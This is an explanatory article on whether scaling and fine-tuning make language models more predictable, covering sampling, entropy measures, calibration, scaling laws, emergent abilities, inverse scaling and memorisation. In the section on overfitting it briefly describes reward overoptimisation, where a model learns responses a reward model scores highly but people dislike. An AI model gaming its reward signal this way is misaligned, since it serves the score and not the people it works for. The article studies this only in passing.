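# Do larger and more heavily fine-tuned language models behave more predictably?

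## What it means for a language model to be predictable

Systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are neural networks that continue text. The two main ways developers change such a model are to make it larger and to train it further. A larger model has more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and usually more training text. Further training uses chosen examples and ratings to make the model respond like an assistant instead of just continuing a document. Researchers disagree about whether either change makes a model's behaviour more regular or more fragile, partly because "predictable" has several meanings. For example, a model that gives nearly the same answer every time is predictable in one sense, but it may still fail in places that nobody foresaw.

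### From a prompt to an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the prompt to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. After "The capital of France is", "Paris" might get a probability of 0.95, with the remaining 0.05 spread across tens of thousands of other tokens. A sampling program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. This repeats until the program draws a token that marks the end of the response.

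The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, so it falls quickly as the answer gets longer. If every token in a hundred-token answer had probability 0.9, the model would produce that exact text about once in 38,000 samples. Word-for-word repetition is therefore a useless test of consistency for anything longer than a phrase.

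Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is exp(z_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j. At T = 1, the model's own probabilities apply. Suppose four possible one-token answers have probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 at that setting. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 raises the first answer's probability to about 0.90, and raising it to 2 reduces that probability to about 0.47. As T approaches zero, the program always picks the most probable token.

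Anyone can make a model repeat itself by lowering the temperature, so figures from studies that used different temperatures are not directly comparable. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled at temperature 0.6 and also cut off the least likely tokens. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, sampled at temperature 1, because training fits a model to its data at that setting. Changing the temperature does not change the ranking of the tokens, so if the most likely token is wrong, a lower temperature only makes the wrong answer more frequent.

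### What each stage of training does

In pretraining, the network processes a large body of general text, and at each position an optimizer adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which has not yet been trained to be an assistant. The base model of Olmo 3, a family of models with openly published weights and training data, was pretrained on about 6 trillion tokens, according to Karouzos and colleagues. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompted the base model Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with post-training (all training after pretraining), gave Bush's name and dates in two sentences and stopped.

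Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the text now consists of prompts paired with responses that the developers want it to imitate. SFT mostly teaches the format of a useful reply. Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, was trained on about 2.3 million such examples, all written by two other models.

Preference tuning uses judgments that one response is better than another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second network, the reward model, on many human choices, and then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of responses, about 200,000 of them for Olmo 3 Think. Lambert stresses that SFT pushes the model token by token towards one text, whereas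 preference tuning compares whole responses and also pushes the model away from the worse ones. He says that preference tuning mainly affects style. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, notes that developers often skip this stage when they train models for reasoning and agent work.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores a model's answers with a check instead of a judgment of taste. The model attempts a problem, a program tests the result (by running the code, say, or comparing a number with the known solution), and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) states that every prompt used at this stage allowed such a check, so the developers didn't have to train a reward model and accept its noise. Olmo 3 Think was trained on about 105,000 prompts at this stage, far less material than the trillions of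 tokens used at the start of training.

### Five senses of the word

A language model is predictable in one sense if it tends to give the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. For example, a chatbot asked ten times to name a kitten might answer "Luna" nine times. Most studies of variety measure this kind of predictability.

A model that gives the same answer whenever a prompt is repeated may still answer differently when the prompt is reworded. A patient who asks whether it is safe to drink coffee after taking ibuprofen should get the same advice as one who asks whether ibuprofen and coffee go together. People rarely word a question the same way twice, so consistency across rewordings may matter more to ordinary users than consistency when a researcher resubmits an identical prompt.

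People may also find a model predictable because they can foresee which questions it will get wrong. A traveller who has learnt that a chatbot is reliable about train routes but often wrong about museum opening hours will check only the hours. A model that makes many errors on one known topic can be easier to use than a model that makes fewer errors scattered across topics.

Developers and buyers often want to know whether they can use small models to forecast how a larger one will behave. A company that uses a cheap model for customer service, for example, would like to know whether a bigger one will handle refund requests in Portuguese before paying for it. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that average performance is easier to forecast than particular skills. A model's loss, which is high when the model gives little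 probability to the tokens that actually follow, falls smoothly as size, data and computing power grow together, but particular skills may not improve smoothly. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter version managed 8% and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with weather, where a seasonal average is much easier to forecast than the weather on a given day. Leading models now do such sums easily, but particular skills are still harder to forecast than average performance.

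Last, different models may give the same answer. For example, two students who ask different companies' chatbots for an essay topic might get the same one. Someone who has seen one model's output can then guess the other's, and a second opinion is less useful than it seems.

A language model is "brittle" if its behaviour changes sharply after a small or irrelevant change in the input, or once the input stops resembling the training examples. A brittle model's answers may change when a prompt is reworded, yet be identical across repeated samples of the same prompt. For example, an extremely brittle model might answer "yes" in ten samples out of ten when a question ends with a question mark, and "no" in ten out of ten when the user leaves the mark off. A model that splits six to four between "yes" and "no" however the user phrases the question is noisy but not brittle. Brittleness also makes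 errors harder to foresee, since a user has no reason to suspect that a punctuation mark determines the answer.

Agreement between samples does not show that the answer is right, because a model can repeat the same mistake on every attempt. Some researchers therefore measure error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that varies between attempts.

### Entropy and the effective number of answers

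Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed: H = −Σ p ln p. Using natural logarithms gives entropy in units called nats.

For four kitten names with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the most likely name contributes 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.25, and each of the others contributes 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.23. The total is 0.94 nats. Raising e to that power gives about 2.6, which is easier for most readers to interpret. The model's output is as varied as if it picked among 2.6 names with equal probability, although it produces four different names. Ecologists use the same conversion to calculate the effective number of species in a habitat where one species dominates.

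| Probabilities of the four answers | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 2.6 |
| The same model at temperature 0.6: 0.895, 0.035, 0.035, 0.035 | 0.45 | 1.6 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Entropy over tokens or exact wordings counts two phrasings of the same answer as different answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this with the capital of France. If a model gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, even though the model now gives Paris a total probability of 0.9. The entropy over the two meanings is 0.33, or about 1.4 effective answers.

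Their remedy is semantic entropy. The researcher samples several answers to one question (fewer than 20 are often enough). A smaller language model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Finally, the researcher adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy over the groups. Kuhn and colleagues checked the grouping by hand on 300 answers and found it right about 93% of the time on one set of questions and 95% on another. These were short factual answers, for which it is fairly clear what counts as the same meaning.

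### One plot in many wordings

Stories are harder. Below are two invented sets of replies to the request "Write a very short story about a key".

| Set A | Set B |
|---|---|
| Clearing out her late grandmother's attic, Mara came across a brass key. It fitted a trunk of love letters. | Mara found a key and swallowed it, so that nobody could leave. |
| The old man had left Tom nothing but a bit of rusted iron. Then the desk drawer gave, and out slid forty years of unposted mail. | Mara found a key and sold it to a man who collected keys to demolished houses. |
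| Months after the funeral, Ines tried it on the piano stool. Inside lay Grandad's correspondence with a stranger. | Mara found a key and handed it to the police, who arrested her. |
| What did it open? A biscuit tin, Joel discovered, stuffed with notes that Nana never sent. | Mara found a key and wore it until her neck turned green. |

A program that counts distinct words and phrases rates Set A as more varied, because its stories share almost no phrasing while every story in Set B opens with the same five words. But a reader finds Set B more varied, because all four stories in Set A have the same plot, in which somebody dies, a grandchild finds a key, and the key leads to secret letters.

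Two measures are meant to come closer to how a reader would compare responses. Both use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. Embedding distance is the average distance between all pairs of responses, which is 0 when they all coincide and near 1 when they have little in common. The Vendi score, introduced in *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022), extends the effective number to responses that are partly alike. To compute it, one fills a square table with the similarity of every response to every other, divides the table by the number of responses, and takes its eigenvalues, which show how the similarities divide among independent patterns. The eigenvalues add up to one, so they can be treated as probabilities. Raising e to the power of their entropy gives a score between 1 (all responses alike) and the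 number of responses (all entirely different).

Suppose an embedding model rates every pair in Set A as 0.9 similar and every pair in Set B as 0.1 similar. The embedding distances are 0.1 for Set A and 0.9 for Set B. The eigenvalues for Set A are one of 0.925 and three of 0.025, which give a Vendi score of 1.4, compared with 3.9 for Set B. Semantic entropy would not distinguish the two sets. A trunk in an attic does not imply a biscuit tin, so the rule of mutual implication sorts Set A into four separate meanings, as it does Set B.

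Real models produce sets like A. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 continue a very short story by Franz Kafka a hundred times. In the original, a lost man asks a policeman the way, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns his back. None of the hundred continuations resembled that ending. The policeman tells the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 use a bakery as a landmark. Someone who read only one of these might well have thought the bakery was an original detail.

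Karouzos and colleagues measured the same split between wording and content. On a collection of story prompts, a score for variety of words and phrases rose from 0.23 in the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 in Olmo 3 Think, while embedding distance, which measures variety of content, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The fall in embedding distance is consistent with mode collapse, in which a model concentrates its output on a few responses when many others would do. A study that counted only words would have reported an increase in variety.

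The measures of meaning also need some caution. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 of them on collections of text in which they controlled the number of topics, how evenly the texts were spread across topics, and how far apart the topics were. Average pairwise distance, the most common choice, did worse than several alternatives, including the Vendi score. On real text, no measure tracked all three properties well, and the results for individual measures changed with the embedding model. Their collections held 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia, which are very different from sixteen stories on one prompt, so the ranking may not carry over. Researchers also often compute embedding distance and the Vendi score from the same embeddings, as Karouzos and colleagues did, so agreement between the two should not be counted as two separate pieces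 of evidence.

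## What size alone does to a pretrained model

Larger language models reach a lower loss in pretraining than smaller ones, which means they give more probability to the tokens that actually come next. A larger model concentrates its probability on fewer continuations when the context leaves little doubt about the next word. But where people might have written several different things, it can spread its probability more widely than a smaller model and still have a lower loss.

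### The two parts of the loss

Suppose that in real text a token y follows some context with probability p(y), and that the model gives it probability q(y). If y does come next, the model's loss at that position is −ln q(y). The average over all occurrences of the context is the cross-entropy, and it splits into two terms:

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p / q)

The term −Σ p ln p is the entropy of the text, which training cannot change. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p for every token. The loss is therefore lowest when the model matches the variety in the text, and any narrowing beyond that raises the loss.

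In an invented collection of texts about tosses of a fair coin, "heads" and "tails" each follow "The coin came up" half the time. A model that gives both words a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 nats. A model that gives "heads" 0.99 and "tails" 0.01 has a loss of 0.01 when "heads" follows and 4.61 when "tails" does, so its average is 2.31. The entropy of the toss accounts for 0.69 of that, and the model's overconfidence accounts for the other 1.6. If the coin were weighted to land heads 99% of the time, the second model would have a much lower average loss than the first.

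| Coin in the text | Average loss if the model gives 50/50 | Average loss if the model gives 99/1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair (50/50) | 0.69 | 2.31 |
| Weighted (99/1) | 0.69 | 0.06 |

Now suppose that half the passages are about the fair coin and half about the weighted one, and that each passage identifies the coin a page before the toss. A small model that doesn't use the earlier page does best by giving "heads" a probability of 74.5% every time, the average of 50% and 99%, for an average loss of 0.57. A larger model that does use it can give "heads" 50% for the fair coin and 99% for the weighted one, which lowers the average loss to 0.37. The larger model's output is less varied over the whole collection but more varied on the fair coin, because the small model wrongly leans towards "heads" there.

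Both models are calibrated, meaning that the probability a model gives an outcome matches how often the outcome occurs. The small model lacks information, but when it gives "heads" 74.5%, "heads" follows 74.5% of the time. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, show that a calibrated model's average loss equals its average entropy. Across all positions where the model produces the same set of probabilities q, if the next tokens occur with exactly those frequencies, the average loss is −Σ q ln q, which is the entropy of q. This is true for every q, so it is also true on average over all positions.

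A calibrated model with a lower loss must make more confident predictions of the next token on average, but its average entropy cannot fall below that of the text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate this floor at about 0.32 nats per byte for web pages from August 2026, with a plausible range of 0.26 to 0.33. They measure per byte because different models split text into tokens differently. Their figures imply that loss in the openly published Pythia models falls from about 0.89 nats per byte at 14 million parameters to 0.49 at 12 billion. So even in the largest Pythia model, between half and two thirds of the remaining uncertainty comes from the text itself and should remain in a larger model.

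### Do base models get the odds right?

All this depends on calibration, and base models are often calibrated on multiple-choice questions. A single token is the whole answer to such a question, so the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D are its confidence in the four options. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites an early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), for the multiple-choice case.

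Ravanbakhsh and colleagues ran a broader test on 45 models with 7 million to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they fitted a correction to the probability of its most likely token on half of the texts, then checked whether it lowered the loss on the other half. If a model were systematically overconfident, reducing its top probability would lower the loss. The best correction lowered the loss by 0.044%, and most lowered it by less than 0.02%. More flexible corrections, which could change the probabilities of all tokens, lowered it by less than 0.34%.

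The model families showed no common trend with size. In Pythia, the gain was largest for the largest model, while in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 it shrank from 0.022% at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.001% at 72 billion. These small gains make it unlikely that size alone causes gross overconfidence about the next token, but they cannot prove that the models are calibrated, since a better correction might find errors that the ones tested missed.

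Calibration on tokens does not guarantee calibration on answers, because one answer can have many wordings. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sampled repeated answers to each question at temperature 1 and used another language model to reduce each one to a short canonical answer. They took the share of samples that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated on meaning if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 70% of the questions where its top answer appears in 70% of samples. Base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were reliably calibrated in this sense on four sets of questions when they answered in a word or a sentence.

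This is surprising, since pretraining never scores the meaning of an answer. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibration on meaning is a by-product. If a model's top answer made up 70% of its samples but was right only 60% of the time, lowering the probability of every wording of that answer would reduce the loss, and pretraining should find such a simple improvement. To do this, though, the network must compute how likely each answer is before it produces the first word. That seems feasible for the capital of France. When a model reasons step by step, the answer depends on steps it has not written yet, and base models were no longer reliably calibrated in that case. Nakkiran and colleagues prove one part of this argument and support the rest with weaker theorems and the experiments.

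The results are very different when models are asked to state their confidence in words. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and test, whatever the model's size. Larger models looked better calibrated only because their accuracy rose towards this uniformly high confidence. The calibration error also depended on the questions. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters needed almost no correction on ARC, a test of science questions, but a very large one on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. At least with base models and short answers, a user would learn more about how sure a model is from repeated samples than from its stated confidence.

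### Long texts drift at every size

A model that is well calibrated on human text can still become less certain of each next token as it generates a long text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared the entropy per token of text that base models generated with the models' loss on human text. The two should be equal if a model's text is as varied as its loss implies. Entropy started close to the loss but rose as the text grew longer. A model sees only human text as context in pretraining, but when it generates text, each token it samples becomes part of the context. An odd word makes the next word harder to predict, which leads to more odd words.

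On prose, larger models drifted nearly as much as smaller ones. Cao and colleagues tested four model families with up to 72 billion parameters, using 5,000 prompts for each of three kinds of text, and fitted the gap between entropy and loss as a power of model size. On Wikipedia articles and stories, the exponent was around 0 for the older families (Pythia and Llama 2) and around −0.13 for the newer ones (Llama 3 and Qwen2.5). On solutions to programming problems, it was about −0.2 for the older families and −0.35 for the newer ones. Reducing the gap to a tenth takes a ten-billion-fold increase in size if the exponent is −0.1, and a thousandfold increase if it is −0.33.

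Cao and colleagues explain the difference in terms of rare words. If the r-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/r^α, then after m tokens of training, the chance of generating something that occurred only once in the training text falls roughly as m^(1/α − 1). For prose, α is close to 1 and the exponent is close to 0, so the chance barely falls. More text always brings more rare words, and generating any one of them can derail the model. For code, α is about 1.5 and the exponent is −0.33, close to the measured values. They acknowledge that three kinds of text are too few to establish the link.

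Lowering the temperature or tuning the model to follow instructions removes the excess entropy, but both raise the loss on human text because they also suppress continuations that people write. The temperature that removes the excess is similar for small and large models, so a larger base model may predict each word of a story better and still drift away from the story at about the same rate.

### The loss itself is easy to forecast

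Researchers usually forecast the loss of a larger model with a power law:

L(N) = E + A × N^(−η)

Here N is the number of parameters, E is the entropy of the text, and A and η are constants that researchers fit to the losses of existing models. A similar term describes the effect of more training data. Ganguli and colleagues compare model size, data and length of training to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, in which a shortage of one limits the yield even if the others are plentiful. They report only tiny deviations from the fitted line across dozens of models and several orders of magnitude.

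When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted this formula to families of public models, η ranged from 0.19 to 0.31, which means a tenfold increase in parameters removes between 36% and 51% of the loss above E. The next tenfold increase removes the same share of a smaller remainder, which is why loss appears to fall slowly and steadily on a graph.

However, the formula gives only one number for a whole body of text, and two models with the same loss may make different predictions. Training starts from random parameters and presents the examples in a random order. A number called the random seed determines both, so developers can train the same model several times with different seeds and compare the results. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues pooled the predictions of such models by averaging their log probabilities, then measured how much lower the pool's loss was than a typical member's. Pooling identical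 models would not lower the loss, so the size of the reduction measures how much the models disagree.

In three model families, disagreement between runs trained from different random seeds fell by 27% to 37% for each tenfold increase in parameters, so runs grow more alike with size, but slowly. Disagreement persists most on tokens that are hard to predict, and it was also higher on specialised material such as chess games and chemical notation than on ordinary text. Someone who knows how one large model continues a news article can therefore guess fairly well how another run would continue it, but less well when the text is a chess game.

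### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues collected several examples of sudden jumps in ability, including GPT-3's in three-digit addition. Another was on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, where random guessing scores 25%. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%. Google's code-writing models improved very little as their size grew a hundredfold. When their size then roughly doubled to 138 billion parameters, their rate of correct programs on one problem rose from 6% to 13%. Ganguli and colleagues considered these jumps compatible with the smooth loss curve because any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts.

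*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) attributes sudden jumps in test scores to abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argues that the scoring method creates most of these jumps. A test that requires an exact match gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, so steady improvement may not show in the score until the model gets the whole answer right.

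The arithmetic behind this reply had already come up in a discussion of nostalgebraist's 2021 AI Alignment Forum essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*. A commenter called janus pointed out that if a task requires 100 correct tokens in a row, a model that gets each token right 90% of the time almost never completes it. At 99% per token it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time. Janus took this as a reason to expect sudden practical jumps, since a tool that almost always fails is useless and one that works nine times in ten may be worth building on. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded instead that a researcher who measured accuracy per token would have seen the improvement coming. The two positions are compatible, because the rate of completed tasks, which matters to a buyer, can jump suddenly even when a forecaster can find a measure that improves earlier.

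nostalgebraist objected that ordinary writing is also a long chain of tokens, and yet its quality improves smoothly with size. Part of the answer, he suggested, is that a slightly odd word rarely ruins a text, whereas one wrong digit ruins a sum. He also pointed out that the jump only appears when the accuracy per step happens to be passing through a certain range. A task whose steps are already nearly certain for small models will show no jump at all.

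### Hundreds of training runs

Most graphs in this dispute show one training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many at each size and found that part of the apparent suddenness came from luck. They first trained small networks from scratch on two artificial tasks, using 250 random seeds at each size for counting and 200 for addition. The addition networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with few runs falling between those that had found a method that works on longer numbers and those that had not.

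As the networks got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed ones 5%, and the chance of success is 20%, 50% and 80% at three increasing sizes. The average score then rises fairly smoothly, from 22% to 47.5% to 73%. A laboratory that trains only one model per size might get 5%, 5% and 90%, and report a sudden jump. Another laboratory using the same method might see the jump one size earlier. In the real experiment, Zhao and colleagues could pick out seeds that produced a sudden jump and seeds that produced a nearly straight line.

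They also found a real threshold at three layers. Addition networks with fewer layers all failed on longer numbers. At three layers, a cluster of successful runs abruptly appeared, though most runs still failed. A researcher who did only one run at each size would probably have put the minimum too high.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with the highest loss on any single digit of the right answer, which changes smoothly with the model's probabilities. A smoother measure therefore does not remove every jump, although Schaeffer and colleagues' objection suggests that the clusters should have merged. Schaeffer and colleagues had also allowed for exceptions. According to Zhao and colleagues, about 8% of the tasks with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, stayed abrupt in the 2023 analysis.

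Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took base models from the Qwen2.5 family, randomized the parameters of the last attention layer and the output layer, and continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, nearly all versions of the half-billion-parameter model scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, and above 20%, they all reached at least about the level of guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had no group near zero at the 10% mixture.

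A score near zero on a multiple-choice test is much worse than guessing, and means the model did not produce a valid answer letter. The two groups therefore differed mostly in whether the model had learnt the test's format, which is less impressive than being able to reason about law or chemistry. The 80 versions also shared nearly all their starting parameters, so fully independent runs might vary more. The loss on MMLU also fell into clusters, while the ordinary training loss formed a single smooth hump across all 80 runs. That contrast fits Ganguli and colleagues' thesis well.

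In a third experiment, small networks learnt to turn English statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a shallow rule based on word order. The two rules gave different answers only on the test sentences. With three layers, most of the 80 runs scored around 70%, which means they mixed the rules. With six layers, most runs scored 100% because they always applied the correct rule, but some scored 0% because they always applied the wrong one. Each six-layer network was more consistent than a three-layer one, but nobody could have predicted before training which rule it would follow. Anyone who has to rely on one finished model therefore has good reason to test it directly instead of trusting results from an earlier run.

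### When larger models do worse

Some scores fall as models grow, a trend known as inverse scaling. An early example was TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. Larger models generally answered fewer of its roughly 800 questions correctly than smaller ones did, according to Communications of the ACM's *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better*. The split of the loss into two terms helps explain this, because lower loss means closer imitation of the training text, including its mistakes. If people often repeat a conspiracy theory after a certain kind of question, a model that matches human text more closely will repeat it more often too.

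In 2022 a group of researchers offered up to $100,000 for the best example of inverse scaling. Nobody won the first or second prize, because no entry showed convincingly that the failure would matter in the real world, but 11 entries received third prizes of $5,000. McKenzie (2024), in the keynote abstract *Inverse Scaling: When Bigger isn't Better*, gives four likely causes:

- The model repeats a sequence it has memorised although the prompt asks for something else.
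- It imitates undesirable patterns in its training text.
- The task contains an easier task, and the model does that one instead.
- The worked examples in the prompt are correct but suggest the wrong rule.

In a separate study, James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen gave models more than 900 sentences with words such as "most" and "few". After "few squirrels gather", "nails" is a more sensible ending than "nuts", but the models had trouble with such sentences, and the larger ones did worse. Michaelov told Communications of the ACM that he doubted the larger models were getting worse at "few" itself. He thought they had learnt a stronger link between squirrels and nuts, which overwhelmed the effect of "few".

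Later work found that some of these trends reverse, with performance on certain tasks falling as models grow and then recovering in still larger ones (a U-shaped curve). McKenzie also reports curves that rise before they fall. Ameya Prabhu, one of the organisers of the prize, warned that only some tasks showed the recovery. The trend on TruthfulQA is different in newer models. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* reports that accuracy rises with size within every family, although the smallest models do worse than chance (22.4% for the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, against about 26% for guessing). Newer models also differ from the old ones in their training data and methods, so one cannot credit the change to size.

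Variation between seeds may explain some of the odd curves, because average accuracy depends on both how many runs learn the task and how well those runs do it. On Zhao and colleagues' counting task, average accuracy fell over a certain range of sizes because fewer runs learned to count, even though the successful runs kept improving with size.

### From loss to test scores

A forecast of a model's loss is not enough to predict its test scores. In 2021, nostalgebraist identified the missing step, which is knowing how quickly abilities appear as the loss falls. Even if a model with the lowest possible loss could do everything that people do in writing, the loss might fall by a third along the way with little visible effect, or an important skill might depend on a reduction too small to notice in the total loss.

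Averages can also hide regular trends. In *A Proposal for Scaling the Scaling Laws*, Schellaert, Hamon and colleagues (2024) constructed an artificial test of 1,000 questions in two groups, with ten imaginary systems of increasing size. Scores rose quickly and levelled off on one group, and rose slowly on the other. A curve fitted to the average scores of the seven smallest systems forecast the three largest poorly, while a small neural network given each question's group forecast them correctly. Because the example was designed to make this point, it isn't evidence of how often real tests behave this way. But real tests do mix easy and hard material, and a single overall score doesn't show how a system did on each.

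Zhao and colleagues' 2026 results show another limit on forecasting, which better curve-fitting would not remove. If a skill appears in some training runs but not others, a forecaster needs to estimate both the chance that a model will acquire it and how well the model will perform if it does. If a company can afford to train a model only once, the best possible forecast may then be a probability, such as a 70% chance that the model will handle 40-digit sums and a 30% chance that it will fail nearly all of them.

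## What overfitting and narrow fine-tuning do

Training a model harder on a limited set of examples makes its output on those examples more certain, but its behaviour on other prompts may improve, get worse or change in ways that would not be expected from the examples. Overfitting means fitting the training examples so closely that performance on unseen examples of the same kind gets worse. A model can overfit in pretraining if the data repeats the same text many times, or in supervised fine-tuning if developers make many passes over a small set of responses. In preference tuning, a model can also learn to produce responses that a reward model scores highly but people don't like, which is known as reward overoptimisation.

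### Learning text by heart

A model is about as predictable as it can be when it reproduces a passage it has memorised. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, 2022) looked for memorised passages in GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters whose training text is public. They gave each model the beginning of a passage from that text, took the most probable token at every step, and counted the passage as memorised if the next 50 tokens matched the original exactly. Each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of memorised passages by 19 percentage points.

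Better general prediction could also raise this share, since any good model can continue a list of numbers. To check this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different collection of text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Given a prompt from a page of famous quotations, the largest GPT-Neo model continued with the next quotations on the page, while the smallest kept repeating "to be a man of principle".

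The percentages are this high because the sample deliberately included many passages that occur often in the training text. In a random sample of 1,000-token passages, the largest model completed 7% and the smallest 4%. The largest model also completed more passages in the first sample when the prompt was longer, 33% after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. Whether a model recites a document can therefore depend on how much of it the user pastes in.

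Later work confirms that larger models memorise more, but shows that size is a poor guide when comparing different families. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, ran a similar test on six families of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Memorisation rose with the logarithm of size in every family, but the rates differed by up to a hundredfold between families. StarCoder, which was trained only on code, reproduced nearly 10% of the samples. Olmo 3 reproduced a smaller share than Olmo 2 at the same size, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its larger training set. Most of what the Pythia models had memorised was code and other highly structured text, although the share of ordinary prose rose from 5.5% at 1 billion parameters to 8.6% at 12 billion. The newer Llama 3 and 3.1 models with 70 billion parameters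 appear to have memorised most of several books, according to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025).

A model can memorize only a small part of its training text verbatim. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn and can only be memorized, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that figure holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters could store 3.6 gigabytes, or about 0.002 bits per token of a 15-trillion-token training set.

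Capacity explains why a larger model can memorise more, but not why it needs fewer repetitions. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained small networks on 100,000 random sequences of 100 zeros and ones, some of which came up far more often than others. Larger networks again needed fewer presentations of a sequence, although random digits have no grammar or meaning to exploit. Partway through training, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences with new ones. Accuracy dropped to the level of guessing, then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest of their one-layer networks, with 57 million parameters, learnt some of the new sequences after seeing them once. Practice at memorising had apparently made the networks better at it, and larger networks kept improving for longer. The networks had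 also forgotten the old sequences by the end.

### When a memorised answer stops working

A model may memorise a sentence because the sentence is simple or because it occurred often, and these causes are hard to separate once the model is trained. To separate them, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted chosen texts into the pretraining data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and randomly chose whether each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The 8-billion-parameter model memorised texts from fewer copies than the smaller one did. Models memorised less from the same number of copies when the rest of the training text was five times as long. When the inserted texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, a 1-billion-parameter model had forgotten them by the end.

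The inserted texts included questions from WinoGrande, a test in which a model has to decide which of two options fits a blank in a sentence. Some questions appeared in the training data as multiple choice and others with the blank already filled in. Models did well on these questions in the format they had seen. But when Wei and colleagues tested multiple-choice questions from the training data with the blank filled in, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose, and was even lower than on questions the model had never seen.

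Wei and colleagues also trained models on invented biographies that another model had rephrased many times. With many copies, the 8-billion-parameter model recalled a person's details from the name alone more often than a model trained on exact duplicates. Rephrasing did not help with questions from the MMLU exam, which the model still failed to answer.

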